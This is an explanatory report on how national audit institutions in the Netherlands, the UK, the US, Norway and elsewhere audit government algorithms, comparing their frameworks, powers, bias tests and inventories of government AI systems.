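# How national audit institutions audit government algorithms, and what would carry over to frontier AI models

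## What national audit institutions do and what powers they have

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's independent external auditor of government. Its staff check the accounts of ministries and agencies, assess whether officials followed the law and whether public programmes work, and publish what they find. Examples are the UK National Audit Office, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the US Government Accountability Office. Since about 2020, several SAIs have also audited the algorithms that governments use to award benefits, send out traffic fines or pick people to investigate for fraud. These audits have produced tried methods for examining automated systems from outside. This work is also relevant to the newer question of how people outside an AI company should examine its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

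National audit institutions usually write their reports for parliament. According to the UK National Audit Office's *Who we are*, the office's head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons, and a committee of MPs, the Public Accounts Committee, uses the office's reports to question officials in public. The Netherlands Court of Audit is more distant from parliament. Its *Position and powers* describes it as independent of both government and parliament. Members of parliament and ministers may ask for an audit, and the court usually agrees if it can add something, but the court decides.

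### Independence

The standard text on independence is INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019). INTOSAI is the worldwide association of SAIs, and the 2019 edition reprints, with editorial changes, a declaration that its congress adopted in Lima in October 1977. Under section 5, an SAI cannot work objectively and effectively unless it is independent of the bodies it audits and "protected against outside influence". The next sentence of the section concedes that no state body can be absolutely independent of the state it belongs to. What the drafters asked for was functional and organisational independence, with these safeguards:

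- The constitution establishes the institution and the degree of its independence, and a supreme court protects both.
- The constitution also fixes how its members may lose office.
- The institution may apply for money directly to the body that decides the national budget, and spends its allotment as it sees fit.
- It audits to a programme of its own choosing.

The declaration is a non-binding statement of principle. INTOSAI notes that the UN General Assembly has recognised the declaration's principles in two resolutions. A government can still keep an auditor that won't challenge it, and the declaration's foreword acknowledges that really independent audit requires democracy and the rule of law.

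### Kinds of audit

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) distinguishes financial, compliance and performance audits. A financial audit checks whether an organisation's financial statements are free from material misstatement due to fraud or error. A compliance audit checks whether an activity follows the rules that govern it, such as laws, budget resolutions, codes or agreed terms. A performance audit, called a value-for-money examination in the UK, assesses whether a programme or institution works economically, efficiently and effectively, and identifies where it could improve.

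If an agency uses software to calculate housing benefit, a financial auditor checks whether the total in the accounts is right. A compliance auditor checks whether the payments follow the benefit rules and whether the agency handles personal data lawfully. A performance auditor checks whether the money reaches the people it is meant for at a sensible cost, and whether the agency would notice if the software went wrong.

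Most audits of algorithms are performance audits that include some compliance work, a combination that INTOSAI expressly allows. Auditors take this approach because a ministry's accounts can be entirely correct while its fraud model keeps flagging the wrong families.

INTOSAI's principles also distinguish between attestation and direct reporting engagements. In an attestation engagement, the auditee measures itself against the criteria and presents the result, and the auditor gathers evidence on whether that result holds. All financial audits work this way, since the ministry draws up the accounts. In a direct reporting engagement, which is the normal form for performance audits, the auditor chooses the subject and the criteria and does the measuring. INTOSAI rules out absolute assurance but allows two weaker levels. "Reasonable assurance" is a positive statement that the subject does or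 does not comply in all material respects. "Limited assurance" means only that the auditor's procedures turned up nothing to suggest a breach.

### One audit from start to finish

The Netherlands Court of Audit's audit of nine government algorithms, published on 18 May 2022, is a good example of how an audit proceeds. A project at the court begins with a written proposal. The court's *What we do* says the proposal names the subject, audit questions, methods, applicable standards, costs and risks.

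*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit chose for their effect on citizens and businesses and their risk of irresponsible use. The court also wanted a range of policy areas and types of algorithm, and it required every system to be in current use. Because the court selected partly for impact and risk, the results don't show how common problems are among Dutch government algorithms in general.

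**Criteria.** Audit criteria are the standards an auditor uses to judge what they find. They already exist for accounts, but the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one in 2021, drawing on standards already in force and consulting many government organisations. An auditee could fairly object that the court wrote the criteria it then used in its audit. INTOSAI addresses this concern by requiring criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and by requiring that readers be able to see them. The court published its framework more than a year before it reported on the nine algorithms.

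One of the nine algorithms the court audited assessed the quality of passport photographs for the National Office for Identity Data. The office had outsourced the algorithm's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. It could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly, and it had not assessed the consequences for data protection. The court reported a failing because the office could not show that it was in control, and warned that this could lead to discrimination. The court did not have to prove that the software had treated anyone unfairly. Of the nine algorithms, three met all the basic requirements and six did not. According to the court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), one of the three that passed partly automates decisions about whether people are medically fit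 to drive, which have higher stakes than checking a photograph.

The court recommended that the ministers concerned put their agreements in writing where a supplier builds or runs the algorithm, and keep checking that the supplier honours them. It also recommended that they protect algorithms and their data with effective IT general controls, the basic safeguards around any computer system, such as access rights and back-ups. Finally, it recommended that they check regularly for bias, in both design and use.

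Under the Lima Declaration, auditees should comment on findings within a set time and say what they have done about them. In this case, the State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations involved to address the shortcomings, but the court found the answers from the police and the migration service worrying. The report went to both houses of parliament along with the court's yearly audit of the ministries.

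**Follow-up.** The Netherlands Court of Audit (2025) uses a progress monitor to track what ministries do with its recommendations. It published the monitor six times between 2014 and 2023, and in 2025 it kept the results in an internal database for use in its other work. The monitor is based on the ministries' own accounts of what they have done, so an audit that began with direct measurement relies on self-reporting at this stage.

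### Access to records and staff

Auditors need legal rights of access because an audited body could otherwise hand over only the documents that reflect well on it. The UK's *National Audit Act 1983* gives the Comptroller and Auditor General "a right of access at all reasonable times" to the documents an examination reasonably requires. The same section requires anyone who holds or is accountable for such a document to supply the information and explanation the auditor reasonably needs. The National Audit Office's one-page summary, *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016), describes these as rights of access to documents and staff.

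Under the Act, the Comptroller and Auditor General may examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness with which a department uses its resources, but may not question the merits of its policy objectives. An auditor can therefore report that a fraud-detection model performs badly or that nobody supervises it, but Parliament decides whether the state should profile benefit claimants at all.

The other limit is that, in a value-for-money examination, the auditor has a right only to documents in the custody or under the control of the audited body or a local authority it funds. This excludes a software supplier's internal test results unless the department has secured control over them, for instance by contract. A company also does not become subject to audit by doing business with the state. Under the Act, the auditor can examine certain publicly appointed bodies that get more than half their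 income from public funds, but payments for goods and services do not count towards that share.

Other countries set different limits. New Zealand's Public Audit Act 2001, as excerpted by PASAI, the association of Pacific audit institutions, lets the Auditor-General demand documents and explanations from a public entity "or any person". *Access and Disclosure* (2024), from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, reports that auditors across Australia and New Zealand have access to documents, systems and persons. Access to systems is valuable for auditing software because a model can differ from its description. The Netherlands Court of Audit may see all the information it needs from central government, including confidential information, but it has no right to inspect the revenue and expenditure of municipalities and provinces, even when they spend central government's money. It can only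 ask them to cooperate, so it probably cannot audit an algorithm that a city runs for itself unless the city agrees.

### No power to order a change

Most SAIs cannot compel anyone to fix the faults they find. The US Government Accountability Office may make recommendations to agencies and bring matters to Congress, but it has no authority to require a change (GAO 2014). Under the Lima Declaration, the government likewise remains fully responsible for its acts and omissions and cannot excuse itself by citing audit findings. The SAI may approach the authority responsible for taking the necessary measures.

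SAIs that are also courts are an exception. INTOSAI's *Principles of jurisdictional activities of SAIs* (2019) describes institutions that can rule on the personal liability of people who manage public funds. They can make officials personally pay a sanction or part of the loss. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) names Spain, France and Morocco as countries with this arrangement. The Netherlands Court of Audit is not such a court, despite its name. These powers concern irregularities in handling public money, so they would not easily apply to a biased model that breaks no financial rule.

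SAIs can achieve more through persuasion than their lack of sanctions might suggest. The National Audit Office's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records that the government accepted or partly accepted 96% of its recommendations in the six years to 31 March 2025. But accepting a recommendation is easy for a department, and the figure does not show how many were carried out. SAIs are also persuading people who must answer to the parliament that reads their reports.

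### Algorithms, machine learning and frontier models

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition covers almost all software, so auditors divide algorithms into narrower categories.

In a rule-based algorithm, people write the rules. The Dutch Cultural Heritage Agency, for example, uses a decision tree of "if, then" rules to decide whether the owner of a listed building is entitled to a grant. An auditor can check whether each branch of the tree matches the grant regulation.

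In a machine learning model, a program derives the rules from past data instead of an official writing them. For example, a model might learn from old benefit claims and score new ones for risk of fraud. There may be no line of code to compare with the law, so the auditor has to examine the data the model learned from and its results for different groups of people.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, usually built by a private company. The newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. These are machine learning models too, but their developers do not train them for one administrative decision. A ministry might use the same model to summarise case files and to write the ministry's software, so an auditor has to choose which task to assess before testing whether the model works.

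### Why auditors took up the subject

Auditing government computers is an old idea. Section 22 of the Lima Declaration already called for audits of "electronic data processing facilities", covering economical use, prevention of misuse and the usefulness of the information produced. Auditors later began to examine the calculations themselves. In 2016 the UK National Audit Office published *Framework to review models*, a guide to judging whether the models behind government forecasts and spending decisions are sound enough to rely on. These models are often spreadsheets, and their forecasts usually inform officials' decisions about whole programmes. The public became alarmed when systems began to single out individuals.

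Two cases did most to raise the issue in the Netherlands. One was System Risk Indication (SyRI), a system that bodies such as the Tax and Customs Administration and the Employee Insurance Agency used to detect fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it unacceptably infringed citizens' privacy. The Court of Audit was starting its first algorithm audit at about that time, and SyRI is the first example in its report.

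The other case was the childcare benefits scandal. According to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), it emerged in 2019 that the tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefit. Officials then penalised families on mere suspicion. One victim, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance going back to 2008. There were tens of thousands of other victims, often on low incomes or from ethnic minorities. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists, and being on one raised a person's risk score. People had no way to learn why they were listed, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that Amnesty International blamed the authority's lack of transparency and accountability for leaving parents without an effective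 remedy. Software was only part of the failure, because officials chose to treat a risk score as grounds for punishment, and an audit of the code alone would have missed that.

*Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*, given at a conference in November 2021, explains why the court audits algorithms. The main reason is that the court must audit the government's primary processes, and algorithms were replacing parts of those processes, which risked becoming a black box. The court also wanted to help the organisations it audited and to give parliament and the public facts to use in debate. In 2020 it had published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning with audit institutions from four other countries, including the UK. Irrgang added that the court was also trying to include algorithms in its yearly financial audits, beginning with housing benefit, where an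 algorithm helps determine large flows of public money.

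## The audit frameworks for algorithms and machine learning

Five European supreme audit institutions (SAIs) published a white paper with criteria for auditing algorithms in October 2020. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework in January 2021, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did so in June 2021. Six SAIs, including Brazil's, have since published a joint audit catalogue of risks, questions and tests. All four documents consist mainly of questions for the auditee, but they differ in how fully they specify what counts as a good answer.

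### The Dutch framework

When the Netherlands Court of Audit started this work in early 2020, almost every ministry was drafting its own standards for algorithms, and so were large accounting firms and NOREA, the Dutch professional association of IT auditors. The court found that nobody had combined these efforts or turned them into specific points to check. Nearly all the ministry staff who filled in its questionnaire wanted a single set of guidelines, but officials at three ministries said generic standards would not work.

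The court tested this by trying its framework on three different algorithms: a decision tree that recommends extra checks on citizens' applications, a system that detects unusual objects for inspectors, and a facial recognition system that controls entry to a site or building. It found the risks were "fairly generic". Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they range from a very simple technique to a complex one.

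Differences in vocabulary also caused problems. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and two colleagues at the court, reports that a lawyer and a data scientist can mean substantially different things by "bias", "black box" or even "algorithm". In September 2020 the court and three government bodies brought thirty experts together to agree on terms. The experts decided that a single definition was unrealistic and that it would be easier to agree on the parts of a definition one at a time.

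The framework has 63 questions in four groups:

- Governance and accountability (8 questions) covers the algorithm's purpose, who is responsible for it, whether the organisation has enough expertise, and agreements with suppliers. The court drew here on COBIT, an international standard for managing IT in organisations.
- Model and data (24 questions) covers how developers chose and tested the model, the quality of the data, and whether anyone monitors the output.
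- Privacy (15 questions) follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
- IT general controls (16 questions) covers logging, access rights, passwords, changes to the code and back-ups. The sources are ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security, and the Dutch government's own security baseline.

For privacy and IT controls, the court mostly restated rules that ministries already had to follow. In written answers to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, ministers describe the framework for IT general controls as mandatory. For model and data, the court had no official standard to copy, so it relied on scientific literature and everyday machine learning practice. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues call this the hardest part to develop. It is also where an auditee could most plausibly object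 that the court invented its own criteria.

Each question appears next to the risk that justifies it. One row concerns target leakage, which happens when a model learns from information that exists only after the outcome is known. Suppose a ministry trains a fraud model on old claims, and one column records whether the claimant received a repayment order. Only people whom officials had already found at fault got such an order, so the model will look very accurate on old claims but be useless on new ones, where that column is empty. An auditor could find this fault without building a model, using a list of the model's inputs and help from someone who knows when each one becomes available.

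Of the 63 questions, auditors begin with seven general ones, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns, and whether it advises an official or acts alone. The answers determine which of the others apply. A simple decision tree, for instance, has no hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training a model), so auditors skip the question about them. They then score the answers to see how far the organisation has reduced each risk.

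The framework has no separate questions on ethics. The court listed seven principles under four headings (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency) and marked most of the framework's questions with the number of the relevant principle. It took most of the principles from European Commission documents on trustworthy AI. The framework is also available as a spreadsheet that users can filter by principle. Some of the coding is a little odd. For example, the question of whether the data and the model lead to discrimination is in the privacy group, and the printed framework gives it the number for privacy instead of fairness. If the spreadsheet uses the same codes, an auditor who filters for fairness will miss this question.

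### The five-country white paper

The national audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* on 14 October 2020, according to Benítez Palma's *Auditores de algoritmos*, and updated it in 2023. In its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's Bundesrechnungshof describes it as the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject. It is narrower than the Dutch framework, which also covers rule-based systems. It is written for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods, not machine learning experts, according to AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. The paper contains an audit catalogue and comes with an Excel tool that auditors can use to put together a questionnaire for a particular audit.

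According to the National Audit Office's summary of the paper, developers of machine learning models often concentrate on improving a numerical measure of performance, which can lead them to neglect compliance with the law, transparency and fairness. For example, a ministry might ask for a model that finds as many incorrect benefit claims as possible per hundred investigations. The developer can calculate that number after every change, and might find that adding the claimant's nationality improves it slightly. No comparable number goes down when the model breaks equality law, so the developer's measurements don't show that the change was a mistake.

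The developers almost never own the model within the decision-making process, and the "product owners" who do may not tell them what they need from it. The five SAIs were concerned about cost as well as law, because a model built without the owner's requirements can make a routine task slower. The third problem is that many public bodies lack the staff to build models and so buy them, perhaps without knowing how to maintain them or make sure they comply with the rules.

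This explains why so much of the white paper concerns ordinary management. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, compares auditing an AI system's development to auditing any other project. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom suggests that auditors ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave.

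Other parts are more technical. If developers test a model on its training data, the results will probably overstate how well it does on cases it has not seen. Auditors should also look for well-organised code, records of the hardware and software used, and reasons for the choice of model type, especially where the model is hard to explain. With such records, an auditor who knows machine learning can check whether the developers' results are reproducible.

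The diagnosis is plausible, but the five institutions based it on audits of conventional software projects, a few pilot audits of machine learning, and scientific findings, not on a count of known failures. When the National Audit Office announced the paper, it said that in its own work it was not coming across many cases of machine learning in decision-making.

### The GAO framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 June 2021, sets out a framework with four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. To develop it, GAO reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and held a forum of experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. Officials and outside experts then validated the practices GAO had chosen.

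Each principle in the GAO framework breaks down into practices, and each practice comes with questions agencies can ask themselves and procedures for auditors and other outside assessors. The framework also specifies types of evidence to collect, according to INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*. This makes it more helpful than the Dutch table, which has one column each for risks, questions and ethical principles, but none for evidence.

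GAO's framework also has a separate section on monitoring, while the Dutch framework has only a few lines of questions on it, spread over two groups. GAO's section covers model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in the data a model learned from. For example, a model that learned from pre-pandemic benefit claims might misjudge people who lost their jobs in a lockdown.

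The framework also covers cases when an agency expands a system or moves it to a new application. If a ministry takes a model that finds errors in housing benefit and uses it for disability benefit, the old test results show little about how well it works there.

### The six-country catalogue

The audit institutions of the UK, Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands produced the newest catalogue. The UK's National Audit Office describes it as an auditors' playbook for the whole life of an AI system. It covers governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation and monitoring. Each stage has a checklist of what public bodies should be able to show, and a helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect to find.

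The office's announcement is undated. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which contains the criteria that the Norwegian audit office used in an audit published in 2024, still cites the five-country edition of 2023, so the catalogue with Brazil is probably later.

The Dutch framework already covers change control, with a question on whether changes to an algorithm's code are verifiable. That wording fits ordinary software better than machine learning, because an agency can retrain a model on this year's claims without changing its code, and the retrained model may pick out different people. If change control is a separate stage, auditors can ask for the test results from before and after each retraining. Separating live monitoring from evaluation before deployment also helps, because a good result before deployment shows only how the model performed on the data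 the developers had at the time.

The announcement does not mention generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The National Audit Office covers it in a separate guide for audit committees, published in May 2026.

### Bias in a benefits model

The four sets of criteria are easier to compare if we follow one risk through all of them, such as bias in a model that scores benefit claims for risk of fraud. If investigators have checked foreign claimants more often than others for years, they will have found more fraud among them. A model that learns from those records will give foreign claimants higher scores, even if they are no more likely to cheat than anyone else. This bias in the data becomes unequal treatment once officials use the scores to decide whom to investigate.

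Under the Dutch framework, an auditor would ask whether the data are representative of the people the model will score and whether they contain undesirable bias. The auditor would also ask what safeguards the developers put in place when they made choices about the model, and whether there is discrimination contrary to the Dutch constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. The framework does not specify which documents or tests would settle these questions, so auditors must judge whether an answer is good enough. In the trial on three algorithms, one ministry could point to an outside supplier's test for undesirable outcomes.

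The trial also exposed a conflict between the court's own criteria on data minimisation and fairness. For one algorithm, the organisation had not stored the input data, in order to comply with privacy law. The court therefore couldn't check the data afterwards or establish whether the organisation had followed the ethical principles.

The white paper would have the auditor examine the model's results as well as its data. Beckstrom explains that a model is fair in the group-based sense if it treats different groups similarly, and warns that careless development can amplify a slight bias in the data. The auditor needs the agency's records of how it chose the data and built the model. With those records, an auditor with the right skills could repeat some of the work.

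The topics in GAO's framework include representativeness and bias in data, performance measures, human supervision and drift. A benefits agency would therefore have to show that its training data is clean, how the model performs, and what officials do with the scores they receive. In the newest catalogue, bias would come up in data quality, in the evaluation before launch, after any retraining, and in live monitoring.

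| Framework | What the auditor asks about bias | Document or test expected | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch framework (2021) | Are the data representative and free of undesirable bias? Do the data and the model lead to discrimination? | No fixed list; a test of outcomes for different groups would be one answer | The ministry or agency that uses the model, even if a supplier built it |
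| Five-country white paper (2020, updated 2023) | Does the model treat different groups similarly, and has it learned past disparities? | Records of data, code and model choices; a comparison of results between groups | The agency, from its developers or consultants; a specialist auditor may repeat the tests |
| US framework (2021) | Are the data representative? Does the system perform fairly, and do people supervise it? | Procedures and types of evidence listed for each practice | The agency or other entity responsible; auditors or outside assessors carry out the procedures |
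| Six-country catalogue | Did the body control for bias in the data, before launch, after changes and in live use? | Checklist for each stage; evidence of the controls named in the helper tool | The public body, which gathers evidence as the project proceeds |

In every row, the public body has to produce the evidence, which is reasonable because it makes the decisions about citizens. But it may not have that evidence, since a supplier may regard its training data as a trade secret. Under UK audit law, for example, an auditor may have no right to documents that the audited department does not control. The quality of an audit for bias can therefore depend on a supplier contract signed years earlier.

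### Norway's combined framework

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, helped write the white paper. For its 2024 audit of AI in government, it combined the white paper's questions with the Dutch ones and used the combined set to examine four systems, three built in-house and one medical diagnostic system.

Riksrevisjonen kept much of the Dutch wording but arranged the questions differently. One group covers governance and accountability, and each of the others covers a principle of responsible AI: privacy, equal treatment, transparency, and robustness and security. Equal treatment thus has its own group of questions, whereas the Dutch court had spread fairness across its other groups. Some questions have no counterpart in the Dutch framework and so probably come from the white paper. For example, auditors ask whether the agency compared its model with alternative methods, and how the system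 responds to faulty or manipulated data.

For systems that an agency buys, there are also questions about whether the supplier must report security or performance problems promptly, whether it has provided measures of the model's quality, and whether the agency has enough documentation about the training data to judge if the model suits its own population. The training data is important for medical AI, since a model that learned from patients in one country may do worse on patients in another. The agency should also have arranged support for the system's expected lifetime, or looked into alternatives in case the supplier stops supporting it.

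To assess equal treatment, Riksrevisjonen chose group fairness as its definition of fairness. Under this definition, the auditor compares results for groups of people who are alike in all relevant respects. For example, the auditor might compare how many women and how many men a system wrongly selects for a check. Riksrevisjonen adopted this approach because it is easy to calculate and to relate to the law. The Norwegian equality ombud's guidance also uses it.

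The office also considered individual fairness, which requires equal treatment of equal cases, but it is hard to measure how alike two people are. Counterfactual fairness involves changing one characteristic, such as gender, and seeing whether the model's result changes. This is useful for exploring causes, but it is difficult to correct for other variables related to gender, such as vocational education. Riksrevisjonen rejected a fourth approach, in which a model counts as fair if developers leave out the forbidden characteristics, because the remaining variables can reveal the same information. For example, place of birth can reveal much of the information removed by leaving out nationality.

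Each question gets a score of low, medium or high, a simpler version of COBIT's six-step scale. These scores count as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the office reports the total for each principle as a percentage of the requirements met. It calls this percentage an "activity level" because not every requirement is equally relevant to every system, so a low score may sometimes be good enough.

Averaging the answers can hide a serious problem. Equal treatment has six questions, five of which apply to a system built in-house. An agency that scored high on fairness by design, bias in the source data, representative data and safeguards, but low on whether the model actually leads to discrimination, would get 80%. Readers of a Norwegian audit therefore need the individual answers as well as the percentage.

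Riksrevisjonen also chose not to assess security by design, because the agencies' general security work covered most of it and none of the four systems was exposed to attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. That was sensible for those systems, but anyone who uses the framework to audit a system that takes input from the public would have to put the security questions back.

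### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Four of the eight Dutch governance questions cover whether the organisation has documented its risk assessments, the algorithm's life cycle, its quality policy and its agreements with suppliers. The main objection to auditing from a checklist is that an agency could write all four documents in the month before the audit without changing how the algorithm treats anyone. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses a term modelled on "greenwashing" for the danger that an audit makes a system look more trustworthy than it is. The think tank points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning. A law that calls for one may mean an organisation's assessment of itself, or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

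Unclear documentation can also make a system look worse than it is. In the Dutch trial, the documentation for one algorithm was unclear, but the officials who worked with it had a basic understanding of its principles. An auditor who scored strictly on the documentation would have given them low scores for things they could explain in an interview.

Defenders of checklists reply that most auditors are not data scientists and need a place to start. According to the INTOSAI Journal, one merit of GAO's framework is that non-experts can use it to ask the right questions. Beckstrom also thinks that auditors do not always need highly specialised knowledge, provided the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. Auditors can check the answers to many of the questions. For example, the files will show whether the developers kept training and test data apart. If an agency has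 no record of where its training data came from, it probably cannot examine the data for bias either, so the missing record is itself a finding.

This reply works better for some questions than for others. Anyone can check whether a contract requires the supplier to report faults. It is much harder to answer "Is there no undesirable bias in the data?", because the auditor must know which groups to compare, what size of difference is acceptable, and whether the agency's own analysis is sound. The National Audit Office, which helped write the white paper, says that auditors need to understand common coding languages, use suitable software tools and have a basic grasp of cloud services. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues recommend multidisciplinary teams. A non-specialist with a checklist can find out whether an agency has done a bias test, but needs a specialist colleague to judge whether the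 test was sound.

Published checklists are also useful regardless of the auditor's skill, because they warn agencies what auditors will ask. The National Audit Office says both catalogues give this warning, and presents the newer one as a way to build assurance into a project and avoid surprises at audit. Some agencies will respond only with documents, but others will presumably run a test because they know an auditor will ask for the result.

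### A framework for any audit institution

A more recent proposal aims to serve SAIs everywhere. In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) reviewed existing guidance and concluded that there was no unified approach to auditing AI. They describe the Dutch framework as very detailed but consider it incomplete because it does not deal with AI's impact on human rights in general. They would also separate bias and fairness from the broad "model and data" group, as Riksrevisjonen did in its 2024 audit. The criticism on human rights is fair, though the Dutch framework includes discrimination under the European Convention.

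The proposal grew out of a study that INTOSAI commissioned. A shorter account by Brand, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *AI Auditing*, describes how an audit would work. The auditors first define the audit's purpose, the systems in scope and the level of risk, using the risk classes of the EU's AI Act where that law applies. They then obtain the technical documentation and put selected questions to the auditee, including its legal, data science and risk management staff. Next they assess how the auditee manages risk, write a report that acknowledges the auditee's views, and present it to the auditee. The questions fall under five norms: privacy and data governance; bias, fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; human oversight; and technical robustness and safety. Auditors score the answers from 1 (poor or critical) to 5 (excellent).

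It was a desk study, so it did not test, as the Dutch trial did, whether two auditors would give the same system the same score. Much of the procedure also depends on what the auditee hands over and says, so it is open to the objection about paperwork.

Brand and colleagues, aware of the danger of formality, argue that auditors should not arrive only after the fact with red flags and punitive measures, and that developers should use the audit questions as a design guide. This would probably prevent more harm than a critical report published two years after launch. But it puts some strain on independence, because an SAI that has advised an agency on how to build a model may find it awkward to report later that the model is bad. Publishing the same questions for everyone, as the SAIs have done, reduces this problem, because the auditor gives no private advice.

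### Generative AI and the UK guide for audit committees

Most of the criteria so far assume that a public body or its supplier has trained a model for one task. Generative AI doesn't fit this assumption well, because a ministry that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, did not choose the training data and cannot see them. Brand and colleagues recommend that auditors concentrate on the downstream application, the tool built on top of the language model. For a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, auditors would examine the chatbot and its answers. This makes the audit manageable but leaves the underlying model mostly unexamined.

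The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) is for a different audience, the audit and risk assurance committees that oversee risk and controls within a public body. Their members question the body's managers, often long before the national auditor takes an interest. Many members are not technical, and the guide gives them questions on strategy, leadership, data, security, pilots and scaling up. They could ask whether an AI project addresses a clear opportunity, whether managers know how the underlying data were collected, and how the organisation will decide to stop a pilot. The guide lists bias among the risks that a pilot should manage. The committee needs to know that somebody is dealing with it, but leaves the testing to others.

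The guide covers text generators, virtual assistants and coding tools alongside older systems such as fraud detection. It distinguishes models an organisation develops itself from ready-made models it uses as a cloud service. An organisation can also take a middle course and tailor a ready-made model, for instance by having it draw on a trusted set of internal documents. Each option calls for different skills, so a department that can run one safely may not be able to run another.

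For a body that audits value for money, the office is unusually lenient about experiments. It calls judging them by the same standards as established technology a "major flaw", since innovation takes longer and fails more often. It is stricter about claims of savings. According to the guide, evidence from government and business does not yet show that AI's promised productivity gains produce substantial savings for whole organisations. A few minutes saved on many separate tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time.

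The guide also highlights AI embedded in ordinary software. Microsoft 365 includes Copilot and Google Workspace includes Gemini by default, and other products use AI in the background, where users may not notice it. Committees should ask who is accountable for AI inside such third-party products. Few of the questions from 2020 and 2021 would work here, because an agency that gets a model through a software update may have no project plan, no record of design choices and no developer for the auditor to interview.

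## Surveys and inventories of government algorithms

Before auditors can ask an agency questions like these, they need to know which systems it runs, and governments often have no complete list. Several SAIs have therefore asked public bodies to report their algorithms, and a few have compared the answers with official inventories. The results give a rough idea of how widely governments use AI and for what purposes, but much less information about how well the systems work, because most of the figures come from officials describing their own organisations.

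### The Dutch count of 2021

For its 2021 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked every ministry to name its most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms. A predictive algorithm forecasts something, such as the number of calls to a call centre. A prescriptive one indicates what to do, such as what level of benefit to pay. The court asked only for algorithms with a substantial impact on the government's behaviour or on decisions about particular cases, citizens or businesses. It included both algorithms whose rules were written by people and those whose rules were learned from data.

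The ministries named 86 algorithms, 29 of which made decisions automatically. About 60% were predictive, and at most 10% used sophisticated techniques. Half automated routine administrative work, a quarter helped staff run operations, and a quarter picked out cases for closer examination. The operational tools included a sonar system that locates objects on the seabed before hydraulic works begin. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs used one of the tools for picking out cases to sort visa applications into those likely to succeed and those that were complex or risky.

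The court concluded that only simple administrative algorithms made decisions automatically, and that these had no substantial impact on citizens. That sounds a little too reassuring given one of its own examples of such an algorithm, the Cultural Heritage Agency's decision tree for grants to owners of listed buildings. An error in the decision tree may be unlikely, but it would matter to the owner.

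The 86 algorithms are also not a complete count of such algorithms in the Dutch government. The questionnaire asked each ministry for representative examples and had space for ten, although the court described that number as indicative. Almost all the ministries, and the government's chief information officer, admitted that they had no comprehensive central list. The court did not check whether the ministries' answers were complete, so its finding of no fully self-learning algorithms means only that no ministry reported one.

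### The Dutch count of 2024

Three years later, the court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) counted again in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). This was a "focus investigation", a quick factual study without judgements or recommendations. The court chose 70 organisations for their direct or indirect impact on citizens and businesses, and all of them replied. Three ministries answered together, so the figures for organisations add up to 69.

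This time the court used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. Its main criterion is that a system infers from its input how to generate output. The court took this to cover algorithms that learn their instructions from data, which excludes a decision tree whose rules officials wrote by hand. It asked about current systems and any experiments from the past five years. It left out military and national security systems, and AI that officials use on their own initiative.

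The organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 120 were in use. Another 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The total is not comparable with the 86 counted in 2021, so it does not show how much use grew. The 2021 count covered only high-impact algorithms, including handwritten rules, while the later one excluded handwritten rules but included everything from antivirus software to abandoned trials.

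Of the 69 organisations, 40 used AI, 15 were only experimenting and 14 had no experience of it. The police used the most systems (23), followed by the Employee Insurance Agency, UWV (10). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, an English summary, reports that 88% of organisations had no more than three systems, a figure that includes the 29 with none in use. Of the 40 that used AI, 32 (80%) had three or fewer.

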